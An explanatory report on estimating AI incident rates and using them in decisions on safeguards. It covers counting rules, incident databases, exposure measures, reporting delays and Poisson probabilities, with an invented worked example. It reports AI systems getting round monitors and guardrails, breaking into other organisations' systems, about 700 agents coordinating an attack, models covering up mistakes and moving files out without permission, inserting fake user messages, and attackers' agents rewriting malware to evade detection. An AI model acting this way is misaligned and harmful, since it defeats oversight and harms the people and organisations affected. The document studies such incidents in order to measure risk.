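# Estimating how often AI incidents happen, and using the estimate to decide on safeguards

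## Incident rates, probabilities and safeguards: the basic terms

AI incident forecasting uses records of past harm from AI systems to estimate how likely further harm is over a given future period. It borrows from insurance, epidemiology and reliability engineering, where people have long had to estimate the likelihood of rare bad events. Someone who runs, supervises or insures an AI system wants to know how likely a serious incident is in the next three months, and whether the risk is low enough to loosen a safeguard that hinders legitimate users.

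Developers answer a version of this question in their risk reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), taking its safeguards into account. It called the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and the risk of novel chemical or biological weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months, so each rating has to hold for about that long. But the ratings are given in words, and "very low" might mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another, so a later count of incidents can hardly prove such a rating wrong.

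Regulators have a similar gap. The EU AI Act and its code of practice oblige providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to collect and analyse data after release, but neither text specifies a method of analysis, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Insurers need the number most directly, because they have to set a price. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risk for insurance policies and evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident data. However, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing warns that insurers may be unable to write policies for catastrophic AI events, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*.

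### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or behaviour caused harm or exceeded a stated limit, as determined by a written rule. If a chatbot writes working malware and the user then attacks a hospital with it, that is an incident under almost any rule. Events in which nobody was hurt are harder to classify.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with legal ones and finds that laws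 differ in the same way. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act generally requires harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such an event would be included in a Californian count of incidents, but not in a European one unless it led to harm.

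A workable rule for what counts as an incident can be short. To assemble its 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checked each report from the OECD's news-based incident monitor to see whether harm occurred and whether an AI system contributed to it. The researchers then merged records of the same event from three databases so that each event counted only once.

The rule also has to define what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the choice can affect the estimate more than anything else. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two conversations and the 2025 entries covered between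 10,014 and 110,025, because an entry can describe a single death or a pattern across a whole platform. Entries therefore rose sixfold, while conversations rose at least five-thousandfold. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one as "the rise in incidents" has to state whether it counts entries or conversations.

### Base rate, exposure and window

The base rate is how often a defined kind of event has happened, per unit of time or use, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. For example, if coding agents of a certain type have wiped a customer's files once in every 200,000 runs, an estimate for the next customer starts from that rate.

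People tend to overlook the base rate, which is how common a condition is in the group being tested. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with the standard example of breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7%, which is far lower than the test's accuracy might suggest.

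Alarms about AI misuse also need checking before they are counted as incidents. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a Claude model then searched the contractors' side of some 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose. Staff read the 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The 1,197 alarms therefore yielded no confirmed incident, and a forecaster who had counted them all as incidents would have greatly overestimated the base rate.

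Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an incident, measured in sessions, queries, agent runs, miles driven or users. A coding agent that performs a million runs a month has ten times the exposure of one that performs 100,000, and if the two are equally reliable, it will produce about ten times as many failures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where a crash count can't be used to estimate risk without knowing how much driving it covers. Few AI systems have a measure of exposure as good as miles, so it is hard to choose what to divide the incident count by, and the count itself is incomplete because many incidents go unreported.

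The window is the future period that a probability covers, such as the three months until a developer's next risk report. A probability without a window has no definite meaning, because a small monthly chance that persists becomes a near certainty over enough years.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes these choices explicit: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event and T is the timeframe. Their timeframe is the calendar year over which they count past events. A forecaster also needs a window, the future period that the forecast covers, which can differ in length from the timeframe.

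### Expected counts, probabilities and changing rates

"Two incidents a year" is an expected count, the average number of incidents in a period. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1, and it does not determine how likely at least one incident is. Suppose one assistant has exactly two incidents every year, while another has none in nine years out of ten and twenty in the remaining year, when a working attack spreads. Both average two a year, but the chance of at least one incident next year is 100% for the first and 10% for the second.

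One relation holds however the incidents fall. Write N for the number of incidents in the window. The expected count is then a sum of probabilities:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + …

The probability of at least one incident can't exceed the expected number of incidents, because the expected number is that probability plus the probabilities of at least two incidents, at least three, and so on. If the expected number for the next month is 0.05, the probability of at least one incident is at most 5%. It is lower if several incidents could happen in the same month, and the difference is the expected number of incidents beyond the first. To calculate the exact probability, a forecaster needs an assumption about how incidents arrive. The usual one is a Poisson process, in which incidents arrive independently of one another at a given rate.

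That rate may change over time. The hazard rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of time at a given moment. On the day someone publishes a working jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions, an assistant's hazard rate may be many times what it was the day before, even though no incident has happened yet. People can't observe the hazard rate directly, so they infer it from incidents. The OECD's term "AI hazard" refers to an event, not a rate.

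A stationary rate is a hazard rate that stays the same over the period studied. A translation tool might have a nearly stationary rate if its developer never updates it and the same number of people use it in the same way each month. An assistant whose user base triples in a year probably has a non-stationary rate per month, even if the chance of harm in each session stays the same. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction when they separate the background level of a disease from an outbreak, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI incidents.

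Even when the incident rate is stationary, incidents are unevenly spaced by chance, so a system whose risk has not changed can have a quiet year followed by a bad one. This makes a real change in risk hard to recognise when only a handful of incidents have been recorded.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of an incident or the harm it does. Examples include access limits, monitoring, a pause in deployment, and a misuse classifier, which is a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests or outputs and intervenes.

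Anthropic loosened a classifier of this kind on 7 August 2026. When it launched its model Claude Fable 5, the original classifier blocked almost all biology queries, and the system passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that many legitimate users lost access to the better model, but the company could release it weeks or months earlier without risking a potentially catastrophic misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the revised classifier reduced the number of biology queries sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it.

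Blocking fewer requests does not necessarily lead to more incidents. If the classifier has become better at distinguishing questions about lab results from questions about growing a pathogen, the hazard rate may not change at all. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement gives a figure only for the reduction in inconvenience, not for the danger, and deciding on such a change requires some estimate of both. It also requires a judgment about severity, since risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be.

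A base rate also depends on the safeguards in place when it was measured. A rate measured while a classifier was running is much weaker evidence about the system without it. Interpreting the rate requires knowing whether the classifier was running. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flagged traffic, so a clean log from those eleven months provided no evidence of how often incidents occurred. The Next Web reports that the company has since revised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

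### Misuse and system failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, separates malicious use, in which someone intends harm, from malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits. It also has a third category, broad societal harms, which seldom occur as countable events. The distinction between malicious use and malfunctions matters for forecasting because estimates of their rates go out of date for different reasons.

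Past misuse can be a poor guide to future misuse because people change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, which the company links to Russia, that used AI agents to automate this. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. These products were ordinary security software, not Anthropic's own classifiers, but an attacker can use the same process against either. Methods also spread between attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a way of running largely autonomous attacks that it had seen in a single campaign, and by the time of the 2026 report it was seeing it in every class of attacker it investigated. These cases show that attackers adapt, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because the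 company chose them as the most notable and novel it had found.

Past failures can be a poor guide because both the software and the setting it runs in change. Years of records from text-only chatbots contain no case of one breaking into another company's computers. Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that four of its models have done so, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In that edition, the company also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but maintained that its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating.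 An outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, provides a limited check because it relied only on the company's report.

Some incidents involve both misuse and failure. A safeguard can break because an attacker found a way past it or because someone misconfigured it, and in the second case the failure makes misuse possible. Such incidents are hard for databases to classify. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that after hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database recorded both the hackers and the company as deployers of the system. A forecaster who wants separate rates for misuse and failure needs a rule for such cases before counting incidents.

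### A worked example

This example is invented, and its numbers are not typical of any real product. A company has run an AI assistant with a misuse classifier for 24 months. In that time, four events have counted as serious incidents under the company's written rule.

| | Months 1–12 | Months 13–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 30 million |
| Months with a serious incident | 6 | 14, 19, 23 |

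Users complain that the classifier blocks harmless requests, and the company is considering a looser setting for the next three months. The company's raw rate is 4 incidents in 24 months. Supporters of the change can argue that this is low for 40 million sessions, while opponents can point out that three of the four incidents happened in the second year.

To decide between them, the company first has to choose what to count and what to divide by, then convert the rate into a probability for the three months. It has to work out what testing can show about failures too rare to have appeared so far, and whether the rate has really changed or only appears to have. If it has changed, the company needs an estimate that does not rely on the two-year average. The company also has to judge how much of the record still applies after the model or classifier changes. It can then weigh the chance of harm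 against the disadvantage of turning away legitimate users.

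## Counting incidents and choosing what to divide by

Before the company in the example can divide its four serious incidents by its 40 million sessions, it has to define what counts as one incident, choose a source of reports, correct for late or missing reports, and choose a measure of exposure. Anyone working from public data has to do the same, usually with much worse records.

The steps matter because a count of reported incidents mixes three quantities, as both Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues point out. Write E for exposure, λ for the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and q for the share of incidents that reach the record. On average, the number of reported incidents R is then

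R = E × λ × q

Only λ describes how dangerous the system is each time someone uses it. If R doubles, the system may have become twice as dangerous, but it may also have twice as many users, or journalists may have become twice as interested in it. Between two periods, the equation becomes

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (λ₂/λ₁) × (q₂/q₁)

If the share of incidents that people report, q, stays the same, the last factor is 1. A forecaster can then estimate how the risk has changed without knowing how many incidents went unreported, which is why Mengesha and colleagues compare years instead of estimating an absolute rate. But q often changes too.

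### Writing the counting rule

Mengesha and colleagues use a template called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They modelled it on a format that doctors use to frame clinical questions. For self-harm, they ask in how many conversations per calendar year a chatbot encourages or fails to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, out of all the chatbot conversations in which US users seek support over them.

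Each part of that question changes the count. The subject is a conversation, so a person who returns ten times can count ten times. The count also includes conversations after which nobody was harmed, because the risk event is a bad response. An analyst who wanted to count deaths would need a different question and would find far fewer cases.

A question can also be too narrow. If it covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, few records will match it fully and many will match it partly, such as those about adults, or about teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should widen the question.

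Deciding what counts as one incident is especially hard when many AI systems act together. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a repository for software and AI models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays a report in the Guardian, an investigation found that about 700 agents had worked together and built a message board to coordinate. Someone counting incidents could record the attack as one incident or count each agent separately and record about 700.

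For someone estimating the chance of another such attack next quarter, this attack counts as one incident. The agents shared a target and a means of communication, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often attacks begin. A forecaster who entered 700 incidents for the year would get an average of 58 a month and greatly overestimate the chance of any attack in a given month.

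If the question is what share of agents will join an attack, 700 is the right numerator, but the denominator must also be a number of agents. Dividing 700 agents by a number of companies or months gives a figure with no clear use.

Insurers face the same choice when they decide whether several losses fall under one limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers consider specifying in the contract what links separate losses into a single event. An incident record can similarly give each event one row, with separate columns for the number of agents, victims and organisations. The analyst can then count events to estimate frequency and use the columns to estimate severity.

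Existing records don't count incidents in a consistent way. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of several organisations. Anthropic's listing documents give the number as four, because they count the models involved. A single entry in the AI Incident Database may cover a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with a fake image of their missing puppy, or the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. In the OECD's news monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry covering more than 300 incidents from July, because they reached the news in a single report.

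### Choosing a source

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) and Mother Jones relay figures from four sets of records, which differ enormously:

| Record | What one case is | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm that editors find in public reports | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | An event that software finds in the news and labels as an incident or hazard | 435 in one month at the start of 2026, with an average above 300 in recent months |
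| Loss of Control Observatory | A user's post on X with clear signs of scheming or related behaviour by an AI system | 158 in June 2026, 306 in July |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own investigations | A case in which a model got round monitors or guardrails, mostly in internal tests | Tens of thousands in September 2026 |

The AI Incident Database has grown faster since those annual figures. Its roundup for August to October 2025 listed 101 new entries (Atherton, 2025), and its roundup for May to July 2026 listed 148 (Atherton, 2026). The database's front page had reached entry 1697 by 19 September, an increase of 79 entries in about seven weeks.

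However, these are the entries that editors added during the period, and many of the events happened earlier. Daniel Atherton, who compiles the roundups, warns that the groupings partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After he saw reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, he worked backwards through the local press to find earlier cases. At least 13 of the 148 new entries have Kosovo in their titles. That number reflects his search, so treating the roundup as a measure of risk would wrongly make Kosovo look like one of the most dangerous places in the world for AI incidents.

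The OECD's monitor avoids that problem by collecting news automatically, but it applies a broad rule. It classed a 5% staff cut at Barclays as an incident, with the automated explanation that job losses from AI harm a community. It also counted technology platforms' failure to use AI tools that could detect child sexual abuse. Both may be serious harms, but neither helps to predict how often a chatbot will assist an attacker. The monitor lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Since the volume of AI news is a rough measure of media attention, the rise in the monthly count is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

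The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for cases where an AI system acts against its user's intentions, for example by inserting a fake user message to simulate consent. According to Sina, the centre's report of 28 August says that most of these cases did no major harm. A case enters the record only if someone notices it, thinks it important and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's posts came from software developers. The count therefore misses most people who never post about their work, and it depends on how many developers use AI agents and how much they post about them.

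The 94% rise from June to July also looks less dramatic beside the rest of the year, because June was low. July's 306 cases average 9.9 a day, below the observatory's March peak of 10.5. In the 30 days to 7 August the average reached a new high of 11.3 a day, about 8% above the March peak. By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 cases.

Axios reported the tens of thousands of cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, citing unnamed sources. Most of the test results are not public, and the sources knew of no tangible harm from them. In the weeks before the report, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", including models that covered up mistakes or moved files onto the open internet without permission. The counts differ partly because of secrecy, and partly because the larger one includes every time a model got past a guardrail in a test that gave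 it the chance to, whereas the six are unexpected actions that OpenAI chose to describe.

No source is best for every purpose. A forecaster should choose the one whose counting rule most closely matches the event being forecast and keep using it, because a change of source can look like a change in risk. A change in how records are sorted can have the same effect. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. Switching to a different model may change the number of incidents in a category even when no new incident has occurred.

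### Correcting for late and missing reports

Some incidents enter the AI Incident Database years after they were first reported. In September 2026 it added a case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, although a local television station had covered it in October 2022. Recent events can also be missing. Atherton notes that several developments involving AI agents near the end of July missed the cutoff for the May to July 2026 roundup and will appear in the next one.

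Delays make the latest months look safer than they were. To correct for this, a forecaster estimates the share of reports that normally arrive within a given time, and divides the count so far by that share. If F(d) is the share that arrive within d days and n is the number of incidents known after d days, the corrected count is

n / F(d)

Data on self-driving cars from Abraham and colleagues can be used to correct an incident count for late reports. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. They fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The curve implies a median delay of only about 17 days, with about 59% of reports arriving within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. If a forecaster knows of 20 incidents that happened 90 days ago, the corrected count is 20 / 0.74, or about 27.

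The correction works only if delays follow the same pattern as before. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day since 2021, so a correction based on self-driving cars would greatly overstate the number of deepfake reports still to come. An editor who searches old newspapers can also add years of late reports at once. If nobody has reported any incidents from a given month, the corrected count is still zero, because zero divided by any share is zero. This is a serious limitation for the self-driving series, in which 57% of months have no incidents.

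Reports that never arrive are harder to deal with. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one database has 40 incidents of some type, another has 30, and 12 appear in both. The second database has found 12 of the first one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, and its own list has 30, there were about 100 in total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

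This assumes that appearing in one list makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Two databases that both rely on news reports break that assumption, because both will include the famous cases and miss the obscure ones. Their overlap will be too large, which makes the estimate of the total too low.

The best check is a record that companies must file by law. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total miles every year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

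The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in step and 0 means no linear relationship. At that level, one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database series to allow for late reports raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a shift of two months, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. Late reporting therefore does not explain most of the mismatch.

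The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the counts. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In more than half the months, the database had no incidents at all, although California recorded at least one collision in every month. Of the five dates at which the state's series shifted, only two appeared in the database series.

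The comparison has weaknesses. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but the period it states has only 74. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which may account for some of the difference. A news-based record is also unlikely to include every minor collision. It may still be a reasonable guide to serious crashes, which the test did not examine separately. But self-driving cars get unusually close press attention, so if news counts don't track their collisions, they are unlikely to track chatbot failures that happen in private.

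### Choosing the exposure measure

Michael Santoro, a management professor who advised the project behind the phase model, calls the lack of a usable measure of exposure the most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) contrasts self-driving cars, where regulators can measure exposure in miles, with hiring. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, and therefore how often it has a chance to discriminate.

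A hospital could divide its count of AI incidents by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which an AI system is active. If AI contributes to harm in two of 1,000 encounters, and each encounter involves 10 AI-assisted decisions and 300 outputs, the rate is two per 1,000 encounters, two per 10,000 decisions or two per 300,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but the hospital can tell whether the system has improved only by comparing rates that use the same denominator.

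The decision is probably the most useful of these, because that is where the AI can affect care. Santoro thinks hospitals could count such decisions if their electronic records flagged them, which most currently do not. He also points out that even a perfect count would not show that AI caused the harm, since some patients would have been harmed without it.

Even a good measure, such as incidents per mile, can leave the trend unclear. Using California's mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They attributed the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate per mile had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time, so the data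 don't establish whether the cars became safer.

Where no count of use exists, researchers need a proxy. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that eight software projects had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools falling out of use, then looked for a date when the number of incidents shifted relative to this measure. Stars may show how popular a tool is with programmers, but they don't measure how many deepfakes people make with it, since a scammer can use a tool many times without starring it.

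Misuse rates are especially hard to estimate because the right denominator is the number of attempts, which attackers do not report. If a chatbot gains ten million law-abiding users, its incidents per user will fall even if it has become easier to abuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify the trend in either. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by dividing by the population at risk, which they consider a weak denominator, rather than by the number of people scammers had targeted.

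Their method therefore grades the evidence for both harm and exposure:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into an estimate.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range when no public figures support even a rough estimate.
- Tier 4 is a refusal to estimate, for cases where the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

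An analyst can be only as confident in an incident rate as in the less certain of its two estimates, the incident count and the exposure. If the analyst has to guess the exposure, an exact count of incidents does little to improve the rate.

### Self-harm conversations: more harm at a lower rate

Mengesha and colleagues applied these steps to the self-harm question, starting with a search of the incident databases. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three summarised wider patterns. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but most of the apparent increase came from duplicates and general stories. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

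Because databases miss nearly all conversations of this kind, the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate from other figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale these numbers up to include other chatbots, then took the 18% of users who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

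OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to both years, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published tests of its models' responses to estimate that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

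The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds while exposure tripled. The share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues have a name for each combination of trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

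The self-harm case is labeled "mitigating", although by this estimate 1.6 million more conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024. The label describes the risk per conversation, so a regulator who cares about how many people are at risk also needs the totals.

The researchers rate their confidence as medium. They assumed their harm figures could be off by a factor of about two and their exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. On those assumptions, their model gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

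The result depends even more heavily on OpenAI than the number of sources suggests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses. Dividing harm by exposure therefore largely cancels out the number of conversations and leaves mostly OpenAI's test results. Those tests used challenging conversations, so the share of undesirable responses in ordinary ones may have been lower. The researchers also assume that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT did. This is a bold assumption for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

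### An index for the whole industry

Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI systems in general, so that insurers could tell whether the technology was becoming more reliable. No such figure exists, so they built an index of incidents and an index of usage, each set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series include content the companies removed, accounts Anthropic banned, and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

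By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage had apparently fallen to about a fifth of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without one or two of the series. With any one removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and the exception had very little data for 2023.

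One odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the decline. But removing series can't detect a bias that several of them share, such as underreporting. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would have made the news in 2023. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If so, q has fallen, and the index would decline even if AI were just as dangerous per use as before.

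The usage index has a similar problem, because usage can grow without giving people correspondingly more chances to come to harm. Newer reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens, the units of text a model processes, for a small gain in performance, and Google now runs AI on every search. Incidents can also appear to rise because companies that invest in detection find more violations.

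Trout and colleagues argue that their result is conservative in one respect, because the company figures include misuse that the companies stopped and therefore overstate the number of harms. But the index measures change between the two years, so this bias would make the result conservative only if prevented misuse had grown as a share of the total. If the share was the same in both years, the bias would cancel out.

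The choice of denominator also has a large effect. When the researchers divided database entries by business spending, the ratio fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level, because entries roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. When they divided OpenAI's moderation figures by the number of ChatGPT messages, which was possible only for 2024 and 2025, the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. This is the only comparison in which the incidents and the usage come from the same company. It covers a single year and may understate progress if OpenAI's detection improved, but it is a reason to doubt the fivefold decline.

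Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, since it rests on three annual data points. The conclusion also leaves out severity. If a technology's failures became five times rarer per use but each one cost ten times as much, an insurer could lose money on it.

### The rate in the worked example

The company with the AI assistant is in a better position than any of these researchers, because it has its own logs and a written rule. For each year, it can calculate the number of incidents per month and per session:

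| | Months 1–12 | Months 13–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 1 | 3 | Tripled |
| Sessions | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Incidents per month | 0.08 | 0.25 | Tripled |
| Incidents per 10 million sessions | 1 | 1 | None |

Opponents of a looser classifier are right that incidents have tripled. But use of the assistant has also tripled, so supporters are right that it has become no more dangerous per session. The rate per session is the better measure of whether the product has changed. The rate per month is closer to what the company needs for the next three months, because harm rises in proportion to use.

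With so few incidents, small decisions about counting can change the rate substantially. If the incidents in months 19 and 23 came from the same jailbreak and the rule counts them as one, the second year has two incidents and the rate falls to 0.67 per 10 million sessions. If instead a victim comes forward next month about another incident in month 22, the second year has four and the rate rises to 1.33. The company should decide how to count repeated attacks before it looks at the result, and should find out how long its incident reports usually take to arrive.

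The company should also ask whether sessions are the right measure, because most of them contain no dangerous request. If the assistant's growth came mainly from office workers who use it to write emails, dangerous requests may have grown much less than threefold, and the risk from each dangerous request would have gone up. The company could check this against the classifier's log of blocked requests, provided the classifier's settings did not change during the two years.

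## Turning a rate into a probability for the next weeks or months

The company with the AI assistant has had four serious incidents in 24 months, a rate of 1/6 a month. It wants to know the probability of at least one more in the next three months. At that rate, the expected number is 0.5, so the probability can't exceed 50%. The actual figure depends on how incidents are spread over time and on how reliable a rate based on only four incidents is.

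### The Poisson conversion

Assume that incidents follow a Poisson process, and treat the three months as 90 days. The chance of an incident on any one day is about 1/180, so the chance of a quiet day is 179/180. The chance that all 90 days are quiet is

(179/180)^90 = 60.6%

which leaves 39.4% for at least one incident. Days are a slightly crude unit, since two incidents can fall on the same day, and hours or minutes would be more exact. Write λ for the rate per month, t for the number of months in the window and n for the number of slices. As n grows, the chance of a quiet window approaches a limit:

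(1 − λt/n)^n → e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one incident is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 1/6 per month, the chance of at least one incident is 15.4% over one month and 39.3% over three. For the three months, the same model gives a 30.3% chance of exactly one incident, 7.6% of exactly two and 1.4% of more than two.

The derivation assumes that the rate is constant and that one incident doesn't change the chance of another. If the rate is changing in a known way, a forecaster can replace λt with the expected count for the window. Clustering causes larger errors. If an assistant averages two incidents a year but has them all in one year out of ten, the formula gives an 86.5% chance of an incident next year, when the true chance is 10%.

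The formula also works with exposure instead of time. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms whose AI agents all rely on one software service. Incidents arrive in proportion to the total amount of AI misbehaviour, X, which the paper calls diversion, and each incident has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone. Disruptions then form a Poisson process of their own, with rate sλ, and the probability of at least one is

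1 − e^(−sλX)

The company can forecast a more severe kind of event the same way. If one serious incident in four led to a lawsuit, the company would face lawsuits at a rate of 1/24 a month, and the chance of at least one lawsuit within three months would be 11.8%.

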